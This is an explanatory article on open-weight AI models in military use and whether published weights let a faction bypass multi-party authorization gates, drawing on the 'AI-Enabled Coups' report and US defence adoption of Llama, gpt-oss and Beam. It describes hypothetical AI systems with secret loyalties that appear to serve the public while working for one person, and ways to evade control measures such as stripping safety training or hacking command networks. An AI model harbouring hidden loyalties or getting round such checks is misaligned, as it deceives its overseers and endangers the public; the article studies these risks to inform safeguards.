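# Open-weight AI models in military use and the limits of multi-party authorization

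## Open weights and multi-party authorization

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone may download and run. Multi-party authorization is a security rule that allows a dangerous action only after several people have approved it. To keep a small group of officials or officers from misusing a government's AI, some proposals would require enough named people to sign the most dangerous commands to a military AI system before it carries them out. Such a rule governs only the system its designers build it into, so it does not cover a downloaded model that someone runs on separate hardware. How far that defeats the rule is an open question.

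### Weights, models and systems

Most general-purpose AI models today are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the previous layer and passes new ones on. A weight is a number that gives the strength of the connection between two units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the network works through billions or trillions of examples during training, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The resulting weights are stored in a set of files. For a leading model, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and building such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

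A model's weights cannot run by themselves. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, counts three parts in a model: the architecture (the plan of the layers and connections), the weights and other parameters, and the inference code, which runs the finished model. The code loads the weights into a computer's memory, turns the user's text into numbers, combines those with the weights layer by layer, and turns the result back into text, a word or a piece of a word at a time. None of this requires a connection to the developer's computers.

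The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Many systems also include filters that block harmful requests or answers. An authorization rule is another addition of this kind, and an operator can replace or delete any of them without changing the weights.

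### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A closed model's weights stay with its developer or an approved host, and users reach the model only through a controlled service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access. The first four are no outside access, use in an app, use through a programming interface (a channel for requests from other software), and fine-tuning on the developer's service. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to change what a model knows or how it behaves. At the other three levels, users can download the weights.

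The step from a hosted service to a download matters more for authorization than any other, because until then someone other than the user operates the machine. That operator can check who is asking, block a request, keep records and close an account. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that identity checks, content restrictions and oversight of deployment depend on the developer's control of the interface between users and model. A developer who publishes the weights gives up that control.

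Most open-weight models do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, though people often call them "open source". The definition requires the code for training and running the system, enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and freedom to use the system for any purpose. Most published models come without the training code and data. Meta, for instance, releases its Llama models with inference code only and under a restrictive licence. This is a problem for any army that adopts such a model. The Open Source Initiative argues, in a comparison of open-weight and open-source releases, that outsiders who have only the weights cannot retrace how the developer made the model or find where a flaw entered it.

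Someone who only wants to run the model does not need the missing material, because a finished model works without its training data. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it does not stop the model from running. In a 2024 report on open-weight models, the US telecommunications agency NTIA noted that such restrictions can be hard to enforce.

Nobody can recall the files either. When the developer of a closed model finds a dangerous fault, it can change the model for every user on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page, and a hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but people who already have the files still have them and can pass them on. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent. With this protocol, users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another, so no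 single host can withdraw it.

Takedowns still have some effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that removal from the main sites is a significant barrier to many casual users, and NTIA observes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where there is someone to serve with a legal demand. But a group planning to misuse military power is not a casual user, and it may have downloaded the files months earlier. Tse and colleagues describe release as one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out. So a government adopting an authorization rule now has to account for every capable model already in circulation, whatever it decides about future releases.

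Closed weights can also be stolen or leaked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A stolen closed model would raise the same problem as a published one, and would probably be more capable.

### How a quorum rule works

The familiar precedent for multi-party authorization is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. In a US missile launch centre, two officers must act together to launch, using controls too far apart for one person to operate alone. The rule protects a counted stock of physical weapons, which, unlike open model weights, cannot be downloaded.

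In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) extend multi-party authorization to AI as one guard against a small group seizing power. They suggest that large groups of autonomous weapons should act on an order only after several people have approved it, with more approvers for larger changes in strategic objectives and perhaps a court that can veto unlawful orders. They offer this as a possible direction and say they are unsure which rules would work best.

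An authorization gate holds a command to an AI system until the required people approve it. A quorum rule opens the gate once any *k* of *n* named people approve. For example, an imaginary army might have an AI service that can draft orders and send them over the command network. The army names five approvers (two generals, a ministry lawyer, a civilian official and a judge) and requires approval from any three.

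1. An officer signs in and asks the service to draft orders moving two battalions into the capital tonight, and to send them.
2. The serving software, which receives requests and passes them to the model, first runs a classifier. This may be a list of written rules or a second, smaller model. It labels the request high-consequence, because the request concerns troops on home soil.
3. The software holds the request. At this point the model has drafted nothing and the network has carried nothing.
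4. All five approvers receive the text of the command and the officer's name. Each one approves or declines with a personal cryptographic key, so that nobody can sign for a colleague.
5. On the third valid approval the software passes the request to the model, the model drafts the orders, and the service sends them. If a third approval never comes, the request expires.
6. The software writes the command, the votes and the result to a log that neither the officer nor the approvers can alter.

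Some arithmetic explains why a designer might pick three of five. Suppose that each approver, independently of the rest, would sign an improper command one time in ten. With a single approver, 10 per cent of improper commands would get through. The chance that at least three of the five would sign is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or a little under 1 per cent. Requiring all five would cut it to 1 in 100,000, but at a price. If each approver is out of reach one time in ten, a five-of-five rule would block a lawful command 41 per cent of the time, and the three-of-five rule less than 1 per cent.

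These figures hold only if the five approvers decide independently. A commander who fills all five posts from his own circle has in effect appointed one approver. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in code review, where two people could conspire to write and approve a harmful change.

The gate also catches only what the classifier flags. Davidson and colleagues warn that some misuse of AI is hard to distinguish from legal activity such as lobbying, and that some would show up only over many sessions, so they want logs and later review alongside real-time checks. They acknowledge that later review helps mainly when a wrongdoer needs many bad answers from the system, and that in military use one may be enough for a catastrophe, which is the reason to hold a command before it is carried out.

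Only one of the six steps uses the weights, when the model drafts the orders. The approvers' names are in a database, the approvers hold the keys, and the queue and the log are on the army's servers. The army could therefore replace the model without changing how the gate works, and a person who copies the weights does not get any part of the gate.

Davidson and colleagues mention a variant in which developers could train models to refuse help with certain sensitive AI research unless several people have signed off. But a model on its own has only the text it receives, so a user can easily claim falsely that three people approved. Checking real signatures requires software outside the model. The training is also fragile. Tse and colleagues report that once the weights are public, a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training.

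Whoever holds the weights of a closed model can restrict access to them. Davidson and colleagues propose doing this for models without safeguards, which people could use only through a logged interface or with the permission of several parties. An officer who wanted to bypass these controls would have to steal the weights or corrupt the people who guard them. The controls no longer work once a developer has published the weights, because anyone can download a copy and run it without them.

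### The same officer with a downloaded model

Now suppose the officer expects the approvers to decline. He has a separate machine with an open-weight model and enough accelerators (processors, usually GPUs) to run it. It could even be the same model that the army uses in its own service, since an army can require approvals for an open-weight model as easily as for a closed one. He types the same request into that machine.

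The inference code runs his text through the model's weights and returns an answer, which may be a set of draft orders or a refusal that the developer trained into the model. No classifier labels the request and no queue holds it, so nothing reaches the approvers and the army's log for that night is blank. The gate has not failed in an engineer's sense, because it would still have held any request that came to it.

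On the army's service, a single command drafted and sent orders, but the officer's copy of the model can only draft them. The copy has no account on the command network, so he must send the orders himself, under his own name or a stolen one, to battalion commanders who may ask questions. Any locks on the weapons themselves are still in place. The copy lets him get planning help and advice without the quorum, but it doesn't give him the army's power to act. A copy therefore weakens a quorum rule much less if the rule covers sending orders than if it covers only conversation with a model.

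### Foreign armies, authorized units and factions

Evidence about military use of open-weight models comes from users with quite different relationships to multi-party authorization. A foreign army was never subject to it. Such an army answers to its own government, has its own engineers and data centres, and can work on a model for years with official backing. If it adapts a published model successfully, that shows the weights are useful to an organization of that size, but not that a quorum rule in another country has failed, because nobody designed the rule to restrain foreign armies.

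An authorized unit belongs to the state's own forces and runs its model with its command's knowledge. It may have lawful access to secret data and a secure network, and its command can add an authorization gate to the installation at any time. Its results are good evidence of what an open-weight model can do for soldiers under favourable conditions.

Quorum rules exist to stop factions, which are groups inside a state's forces or government that act without or against lawful authority. Davidson and colleagues expect the most likely plotters to be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, who have rank, money and access. But a faction has to hide, and every hardware purchase it makes or engineer it recruits could expose it. Foreign armies and authorized units don't face this risk in the same way.

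Some findings carry over from one actor to another. The same weights, run with the same code and settings, perform about equally well for everybody, so a model that summarizes intelligence reports competently on an army's server will also do so on a plotter's machine, but the plotter will have difficulty getting the reports. An authorized unit's success with secret records is therefore little evidence of what a faction could do without them. Similarly, a faction's trouble in finding hardware is no evidence that a foreign army with a data centre would be limited in the same way.

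Tse and colleagues instead sort the users of open weights by skill and resources, into four tiers that range from ordinary users to actors with means comparable to a developer's own team. These tiers don't correspond to the three actors here, since a faction might belong to any of them. They add that a capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which people with far less skill can then download and run. A faction could obtain a model altered by a foreign army this way, but only if somebody releases it.

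## Three views on whether published weights defeat authorization gates

Careful people can draw different conclusions from the case of the officer with two machines. On the bypass view, his second machine makes the quorum rule pointless, because he can use a copy of the model to get whatever the approvers would refuse him. On the downstream view, the copy hardly matters, because it comes without weapons, network accounts, secret data or troops, and a state can control those separately. On the dispersal view, a country is safer when anyone can run such a model, because the worst danger is a small group that has powerful AI while its opponents have none.

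### The bypass view

The people who have supplied the parts of this argument were mostly writing about other dangers, and none of them puts the whole of it together. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An authorization gate controls only the system that contains it.
2. Developers have published weights that are capable enough for the work the gate controls. (Empirical.)
3. A unit or faction can find the hardware and skill to run those weights. (Empirical.)
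4. The resulting copy can do work that the gate's designers meant to withhold. (Empirical.)
5. Therefore the faction can get that work done without approval, and for that work the gate fails.

Premise 1 follows from how a gate works. Whether the other three are true can change from year to year as models change, and all three must be true of the same model. A model small enough for an office computer may be too weak to plan an operation, and one that plans well may need a room of accelerators. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to generative AI, warns that publishing a model's weights does not guarantee access to it, because many researchers may lack the computing power to run it. Citing the best published model for premise 2 and the smallest for premise 3 therefore does not show that any one model satisfies both.

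The worry behind premise 2 usually concerns weapons of mass destruction. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay on the benefits and dangers of open weights, starts from Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out that its model Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, made a more general point to Canadian parliamentarians. He testified that openly spreading very powerful systems "in perpetuity" could create an unstable world that nobody can control (openparliament.ca). The blogger pgasawa writes in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that no current method enforces safeguards on an open-weight model after a broad release.

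Davidson and colleagues come closest to applying this to coups. They want their controls on models without safeguards to hold against even the most senior insiders, and they warn that any fine-tuning could produce such a model. With published weights, those insiders could do the fine-tuning on their own machines.

The bypass view is hard to dismiss because the users who would avoid the gate are the ones it was built to stop. A plotter has good reason to run the model on a second machine, while an honest officer has none and waits for his approvals. The log then fills up with lawful requests, and overseers might take the absence of suspicious ones as a sign that nobody is plotting.

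Some arithmetic shows what this does to the value of a quorum. Let *r* be the chance that the approvers wrongly pass an improper command, and *q* the chance that a copy can do the same work. If the plotter tries the copy first and turns to the approvers only when it fails, the chance that he gets what he wants is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*.

The imaginary army's three-of-five rule had an *r* of about 0.0086. If no copy is good enough, *q* is zero and the plotter succeeds a little under 1 per cent of the time. If a copy is good enough one time in ten, he succeeds 10.8 per cent of the time. Requiring all five signatures would then lower that only to 10.0 per cent, and would still block many lawful commands. So even when *q* is fairly small, the army gains little by adding approvers.

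But *q* varies with the kind of work. It may already be close to one for writing a speech, but it's close to zero for moving a battalion with a command sent over the army's own network. The numbered argument's conclusion covers only work that a copy can do, so a government could accept every premise and still want a quorum rule for orders to weapons.

Someone who holds the dispersal view would object instead to who controls the gate. If a government could remove every open-weight model from the world, the approvers and the people who appoint them would decide who gets to use powerful AI at all. That is a strong safeguard if they are honest, but if a head of state has filled the five posts with his friends, the quorum rule gives his circle the exclusive access it was supposed to prevent.

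### The downstream view

This view starts from what a seizure of power requires. In *46*, an episode of the interview podcast AXRP, Davidson told Filan that he finds the thesis of Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* fairly compelling. According to Singh, soldiers in a coup mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so the plotters must convince them that the coup has already succeeded. The plotters might take a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody contradicts them, the claim starts to look true. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way, even if most of the other soldiers preferred the old government, because those soldiers would not know how many others agreed with them.

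A language model on a separate machine can't do any of this. The plotters need soldiers, vehicles and a transmitter, and people who can refuse control all of these. Davidson said in the same interview that American military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law and expect the same of their colleagues, which makes it very hard for a US head of state to get their active help.

Future armies may rely less on people, but even there much of the danger passes through equipment that the state controls. Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI:

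- Designers could build the systems to obey one person.
- A developer could give them a secret loyalty.
- An attacker could hack them.
- A small group could rapidly and secretly build its own robotic force.

All but the last require the state's forces to have already deployed military AI, so the state can put controls on that equipment. Davidson and colleagues suggest some that would work whichever model a plotter consulted. Junior officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general would need their cooperation to use a large force. The weapons could also have a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't depend on a neural network behaving as intended.

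A defender of the downstream view accepts premise 1 of the numbered argument but moves the gate to the command network or the weapon. A quorum rule there would control the only system that can act on the order.

The bypass side's best answer is that force is only part of how people take power. According to Davidson and colleagues, exclusive access to advanced AI would also help with traditional coups and with backsliding, the gradual removal of checks by leaders already in office. This help includes political strategy, propaganda and finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards, none of which a weapons lock would affect. Singh's thesis can also be used against the downstream view, because if a coup depends on what soldiers believe, a convincing announcement can help even people with few guns.

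Downstream controls are also partly software. Davidson and colleagues think that a small group with far better hacking ability than everyone else might find flaws in many systems at once, taking control of some and disabling others. A copy that could do this would threaten the network gate itself. They describe AI systems far more capable than those of April 2025. They also assume that attackers have capabilities defenders lack, which is unlikely if anyone can download the model. The attack gets harder if defenders run the same model and patch their systems first, but an officer with a valid account may not need to hack anything.

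The most important thing a copy lacks today is people, but that lack could also come to matter less. If armies replace soldiers with machines, they will lose the refusals that Davidson counts on in the United States and will have to rely on technical controls instead. The downstream view is therefore strongest for an army made up mostly of people, and it gives that army a reason to put locks on its machines before it depends on them.

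### The dispersal view

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research institute Forethought (April 2025), is the fullest account of the danger behind this view. They identify three risk factors.

- *Singular loyalty.* Leaders have always needed soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. AI workers could be built to obey one person.
- *Secret loyalty.* An AI system could appear to serve the public while it worked for someone else. Davidson and colleagues worry most about executives at AI companies, who could have one generation of models hide a loyalty in the next until the military deploys a model that carries it.
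- *Exclusive access.* A few people could have much stronger AI than everyone else, and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons.

The main argument for the dispersal view concerns exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues argue that if everyone had these capabilities, a small group would find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check. They expect access to narrow in two ways. First, the number of leading projects could fall as costs rise or if a government merges the projects into one. They cite an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Second, executives or officials inside each project might keep the strongest models to themselves, particularly once AI has replaced the human researchers who now need access.

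They are writing about systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and they say all three risk factors depend on AI much more advanced than what existed then. Their argument is therefore a poor guide to the danger from any model a faction could have downloaded at the time.

The software entrepreneur Andy Konwinski states the political worry more broadly. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects to the usual remedy, which he thinks is leading to a world where "a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier". AI as Normal Technology's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* presents an earlier paper that also counts the distribution of power among the benefits of open models.

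Published weights have one clear advantage over any shared service, which is that nobody can recall them. Davidson told Filan that people attempting a coup from within the executive would gain a big strategic advantage by controlling powerful AI and denying similar AI to their opponents. A president could order a company to close the accounts of a newspaper, a court or an opposition party, but he could not delete weights they had already downloaded. For someone who fears her own government more than a band of plotters, this is a reason to publish the weights.

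### Whether the Forethought advice supports publishing weights

Davidson and colleagues' case for sharing access widely partly supports publishing the weights. They write that making all capabilities public would do the most to reduce the risk of exclusive access, but that some capabilities are too dangerous for that, and they give different advice for each kind of capability. The last column below compares that advice with what releasing the weights would do.

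| Capability | Who should have access, according to Davidson and colleagues | Effect of publishing weights with this capability |
|---|---|---|
| Military research and weapons | No wide sharing. Several government bodies oversee development and use | Anyone can use it, and no government body oversees the copies |
| Cyber | First the people who secure critical systems, under close monitoring, and others later | Attackers and defenders get it on the same day |
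| AI research | Employees, auditors and evaluators, with no small group far ahead | These people get it, along with everybody else |
| Strategy and political analysis | The public where possible, otherwise many independent and trusted parties | The public gets it, if it can afford to run the model |

Only the last row favours release, and it poses a problem for the bypass view. The officer wants his copy for planning, and Davidson and colleagues think that sharing this ability widely is unlikely to cause catastrophe, except possibly in the case of extremely powerful persuasion. By their reasoning, his copy does limited harm if the people who would oppose him can plan equally well.

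However, a developer can't release the capabilities in one row of the table without the others, because a general-purpose model has a single set of weights. Anyone who downloads a model that is good at strategy and hacking gets both. With a hosted service, the operator can let the public use the model for strategy and reserve cyber work for people who defend critical systems. So the table's advice supports open weights only for models that are weak in the dangerous fields.

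The people Davidson and colleagues would give access to dangerous capabilities are mostly in institutions that others can hold to account, such as auditors, AI safety institutes and several branches of government. They want several parties to monitor the use of these capabilities, and they want AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. Nobody can guarantee such monitoring for a copy on a private machine. A public hosted service would satisfy most of what they say about making strategy capabilities public, so their advice doesn't require downloadable weights even for those capabilities.

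Some critics of open release hold a similar view. Bourgon told the parliamentarians that developers should open all the models they can that don't pose such risks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" and that his company had never advocated a ban. The remaining dispute is over which models have dangerous capabilities and who decides.

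Using published weights against exclusive access is also difficult because companies tend to keep back their best models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* describes this as an unspoken consensus and, as its title suggests, is critical of it. OpenAI approved its open-weight model GPT-OSS partly because it was weaker than the company's closed models, including GPT-5, which followed two days later. As pgasawa points out, weaker open models avoid the safety problem but do not reduce the concentration of power.

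The size of that problem depends on how much a lead is worth. Davidson and colleagues estimate a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, software improvements alone will produce as much progress as three years at recent rates. In that case, a group four months ahead would have a huge advantage over people with downloaded models. This is a single estimate about a future event, but it means that a lag which looks harmless now might not stay harmless.

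Having the same weights doesn't give people equal power either. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of instances of a model as efficient as the human brain. A newspaper with the same weights and one server might run a few. They warn that exclusive access can persist even when the model is shared, if only a few have the computing power needed to get the best results from it. Equal access to advice also checks a coup only if some of the people who get the advice can act on it, and a supporter of the downstream view would add that the newspaper has no troops.

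### Vendor vetoes

A government that uses a closed model depends on a company that can refuse certain work or end the service. This dependence became a practical issue when the US Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed over a contract. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, TechSpot reports, which effectively cut off Anthropic's systems. An army with downloaded weights doesn't need the developer's continuing cooperation.

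There is a democratic argument for this. Voters can remove a defence minister but not the head of an AI company, so it seems wrong for a private executive to decide which lawful operations an elected government may carry out. Amodei agrees that open models can give customers more control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

Davidson and colleagues want to keep the veto, and recommend contracts that let the company and the government each block particularly dangerous projects or deployments. They argue that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power, but could not on his own remove terms of service that the company enforces technically. If his staff run the model from their own copy of the weights, he no longer needs the company's consent. Their Forethought report directly opposes the dispersal view on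 this point, and anyone who cites the report in favour of open weights should say so.

Which side is right depends on who starts the plot. A government that can work without the AI company is safer if one of the company's executives starts it. But when the head of state is the plotter, the company's refusal may be one of the few he cannot overrule. Quorum rules mainly protect against factions inside the state, and against those factions, losing the company's veto is a real disadvantage.

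Buying from several providers doesn't fully resolve this. Davidson and colleagues recommend it mainly against secret loyalties, so that no single developer could subvert a whole army. But a leader needs only one willing supplier, and each refusal matters less as the number of suppliers grows. Davidson and colleagues also note that having several providers gives no protection if they all use AI systems from the same project. Likewise, if five contractors each fine-tune the same open-weight model, a flaw or hidden loyalty in the original weights could reach all of their products.

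### Meta's and Nvidia's case for openness

Meta and the chip maker Nvidia argue that open models make a country more secure, but they mostly mean a different kind of security. When Meta made its Llama models available to US defence agencies in 2024, its president of global affairs, Clegg (2024), argued in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that a worldwide standard for open models would emerge whether or not the United States took part, and that an American standard would be better than a Chinese one. He expected open release to bring faster innovation and lower costs through the work of thousands of outside developers, and he credited earlier open-source systems with helping to find security flaws. Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) repeats the point about standards and mentions ensuring that "our shared values" underpin the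 systems other countries adopt.

Clegg answers the risk of misuse by saying that countries using AI for national security have a responsibility to do so ethically and lawfully. That may be reasonable to ask of an allied government, but it doesn't protect against a faction of officials within that government who have decided to ignore the rules.

Nvidia's case is more technical. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that "safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source", and TechSpot explains that defence users can inspect an open model and adapt it to their needs. Inspection is relevant to the concern about secret loyalties raised in the Forethought report. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to have deep access to a model's internals, which published weights provide without auditors having to ask. They also want auditors to have the training data and code, which most open-weight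 releases leave out, and they expect a well-made secret loyalty to be very hard to detect. Inspection therefore helps an authorized unit check what it's running, but doesn't prove that the model has no secret loyalties.

In July 2026 both companies signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter whose 25 original signatories also included Microsoft and Palantir. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang shared the letter on X and wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity". In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by early August, including OpenAI. He quotes the letter's claim that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safe", since they too can be breached or misused. Axios reports that Amodei rejected the idea that open weights necessarily make AI safer or give cyber defenders an advantage over attackers.

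The letter is right on the narrow point that a thief could take a closed model's weights, and this is a reason to guard them better. But publishing the weights would still make them easier for a faction to get, since the faction would otherwise have to steal them and might be caught.

In cybersecurity, defenders are better off if they can run the same model as their attackers. This supports the dispersal view for software flaws, because defenders can repair them. Access to the same model helps less against a planned seizure of power. A court or legislature could use a good open-weight model to work out what a plotter might do, but it would first have to suspect a plot, and the plotter chooses when to act.

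### Four questions that divide the views

Much of the argument about open models has been imprecise, according to the paper presented in AI as Normal Technology, and a person can hold parts of all three views at once. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says more research is needed on whether open models help or complicate oversight and what malicious users could do with them. The disagreement about authorization gates comes down to four questions.

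The bypass view requires an open-weight copy capable enough to do some of the work behind the gate. The dispersal view requires a much more capable one, because open-weight models must come close enough to the best closed models to take away a small group's advantage. A model between those two levels would be the worst outcome, since it could help a plotter without giving his opponents anything to match the most advanced systems. Measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones therefore matter to both views.

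High hardware needs weaken both the bypass and dispersal views, because a model that needs a data centre is difficult for a faction to hide and for a newspaper or a small opposition party to afford. The two views aren't weakened equally, since a general may have access to machines that a journalist doesn't. The important comparison is between the hardware available to the plotters and the hardware available to the people who would resist them.

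Whether the downstream view is right depends on what a copy can do alone. If it can only give advice, the view is largely right, and a government should focus on networks, accounts and weapons. Controls on weapons won't be enough if advice alone can change who wins a struggle for power, or if a copy can break into the systems that hold the downstream controls. The answer will vary by task and by how much of its work an army has automated.

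The developer may have trained the model to refuse certain requests, which could restrain a copy even after release, and a government might influence which models developers publish or who can buy accelerators. If such restraints hold, premise 4 of the bypass argument is weaker than it looks. But if people can easily remove that training, the developer can prevent misuse only before publication, and a government that wants to stop a faction afterwards will have to rely on controls outside the model.

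## US military use of open-weight models since 2024

The US armed forces and their contractors have had official permission to use open-weight models since 2024, so there is some public evidence of how useful published weights are for military work. Nearly all of it concerns authorized units and the companies that supply them, not factions.

### Meta's permission of November 2024

On 4 November 2024 Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies, and the companies that support them, could use its Llama models. Llama's licence had previously ruled out military applications, as Meyer (2024) notes in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, but Meta made an exception for users it approved of.

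Clegg named 14 partners in the announcement: the weapons makers Anduril and Lockheed Martin; the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Databricks, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, Palantir and Snowflake; the data company Scale AI; and the contractors and consultancies Accenture Federal Services, Booz Allen, Deloitte and Leidos. He described several projects that were already under way:

- Oracle was building on Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents, so that technicians could find faults faster.
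- Scale AI was fine-tuning Llama to help national security teams plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the result's name as Defense Llama and its base as Llama 3.
- Lockheed Martin had added Llama to its in-house AI tools for writing code and analysing data.
- Amazon and Microsoft were hosting Llama on secure clouds for governments, and IBM was bringing it to agencies that run their own data centres.

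On the same day, Lockheed Martin (2024) reported that its engineers had added Llama to LMText Navigator, a tool that processes large quantities of company data on the company's premises, and that more than 40,000 of its US employees were already using the tool. These employees work for a contractor rather than the military, and the company doesn't report how much of their work used Llama.

Scale AI's project is the closest to work that an authorization gate might cover, since people plotting a coup also have to plan an operation. But Clegg listed only the project's intended tasks and gave no results, so his announcement is evidence of demand for such a tool, not of how well the tool plans.

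The announcement changed Meta's policy on who could use Llama openly, but not who could obtain it, because the files were already public. Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* points out that anyone who gets hold of the models can do more or less what they want with them. An Air Force colonel could have downloaded Llama a year earlier, but would have had trouble writing it into a contract, asking Microsoft to host it or explaining it to the service's lawyers.

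A licence therefore matters most to organizations with lawyers, budgets and auditors, including every contractor on Clegg's list. It matters much less to a foreign army. Meyer notes that Reuters had reported a few days before the announcement that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on an older Llama model without Meta's permission. A licence also wouldn't deter people who are ready to overthrow their own government.

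Meta later widened the exception. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*, citing Bloomberg, reported similar access for Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In September 2025 Meta added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and European Union institutions, and said it might consider other countries.

### gpt-oss on disconnected machines

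OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, gave the military a second American option. CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), a short notice of a November 2025 WIRED article, describes significant interest from the armed forces and defence contractors, which saw a chance to build secure offline systems that they could adapt to sensitive operations. This interest does not establish adoption, and the notice gives no number of units or users.

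At least one contractor, EdgeRunner AI, had built a product with gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two gpt-oss models. EdgeRunner, which is also one of Meta's Llama partners, trained the model further for military users and tested it against OpenAI's cloud-based GPT-5. The company's software runs the model on the user's own device. When a soldier selects a document and types a question, the software finds the relevant passages, gives them to the model, and returns the answer with links to the passages the model used. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a small model answer from a manual that was not in its training data.

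The software also has logging and export features, so a command that issues such a device can require a record of what its soldiers ask. If the device is offline, the record stays on it until somebody collects it, so a supervisor may not see a worrying request until days after the model answered it.

Disconnection is a bigger problem for a quorum rule, because a unit with no signal cannot reach its approvers. The unit's command could let the offline model give advice but keep it away from weapons and from sending orders, or require two people on site to unlock certain functions, as in a missile launch centre. Both options are weaker than the original rule, because the first leaves advice uncontrolled and the second relies on two people who probably serve in the same unit and may share a commander.

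### The classified-network agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The agreements are for "authorized operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's labels for environments that hold classified information. The department wants the systems to combine data and support decisions in complex operations.

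Most of these companies are known for closed models or for the cloud services that host them. TechSpot sees the inclusion of Nvidia and Reflection as a push towards open models. Nvidia's agreement centres on its Nemotron family, which it designed for agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks). Reflection, a start-up founded in 2024 by former Google DeepMind researchers, had not yet released any model when it signed, and its spokeswoman called the agreement "a first step". The announcement is therefore good evidence that the department wants open-weight models on its secret networks, but it doesn't show that analysts there were using one in May.

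For comparison, GenAI.mil, the department's main AI platform, reached more than 1.3 million users within five months of its launch in December 2025, according to Edwards. It started with Google's Gemini and later added models from xAI and OpenAI, all of them closed. The largest published figure for US military use of open-weight models is 40,000, and those are Lockheed Martin employees, not members of the forces.

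### Reflection's Beam

Reflection announced its first model, the 501-billion-parameter Beam, on 5 October 2026. The company is offering it to businesses, the public sector and developers as a "workhorse" (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). Reflection released the weights on Hugging Face on 16 October (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*).

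Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) lists Beam's licence as Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that, unlike Llama's, does not restrict the purpose of use. Neither the Pentagon nor any other armed force therefore needs an exception of the kind Meta granted.

According to Deutscher, Reflection released Beam's weights along with code templates for fine-tuning, ready-made settings for several popular programs that run large models, smaller versions that need less hardware but lose some quality, and tools for measuring how a customer's changes affect the model's abilities and safety guardrails. A defence contractor would otherwise have to do much of this work itself. Anyone else can use the same materials, so they also reduce the engineering that a faction would need, although someone would still have to supply the hardware.

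No public report shows US forces using Beam. Forlini mentions the May agreement to supply the company's models to the department but describes no deployment. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rachel Appleton Brings Experience in AI Transparency to an Open-Model Developer* (2026) described Reflection's government work, including an agreement with the Energy Department, but mentioned no military use. The lack of reported use isn't surprising so soon after release. The Pentagon spent months on security tests before approving ChatGPT even for unclassified work, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

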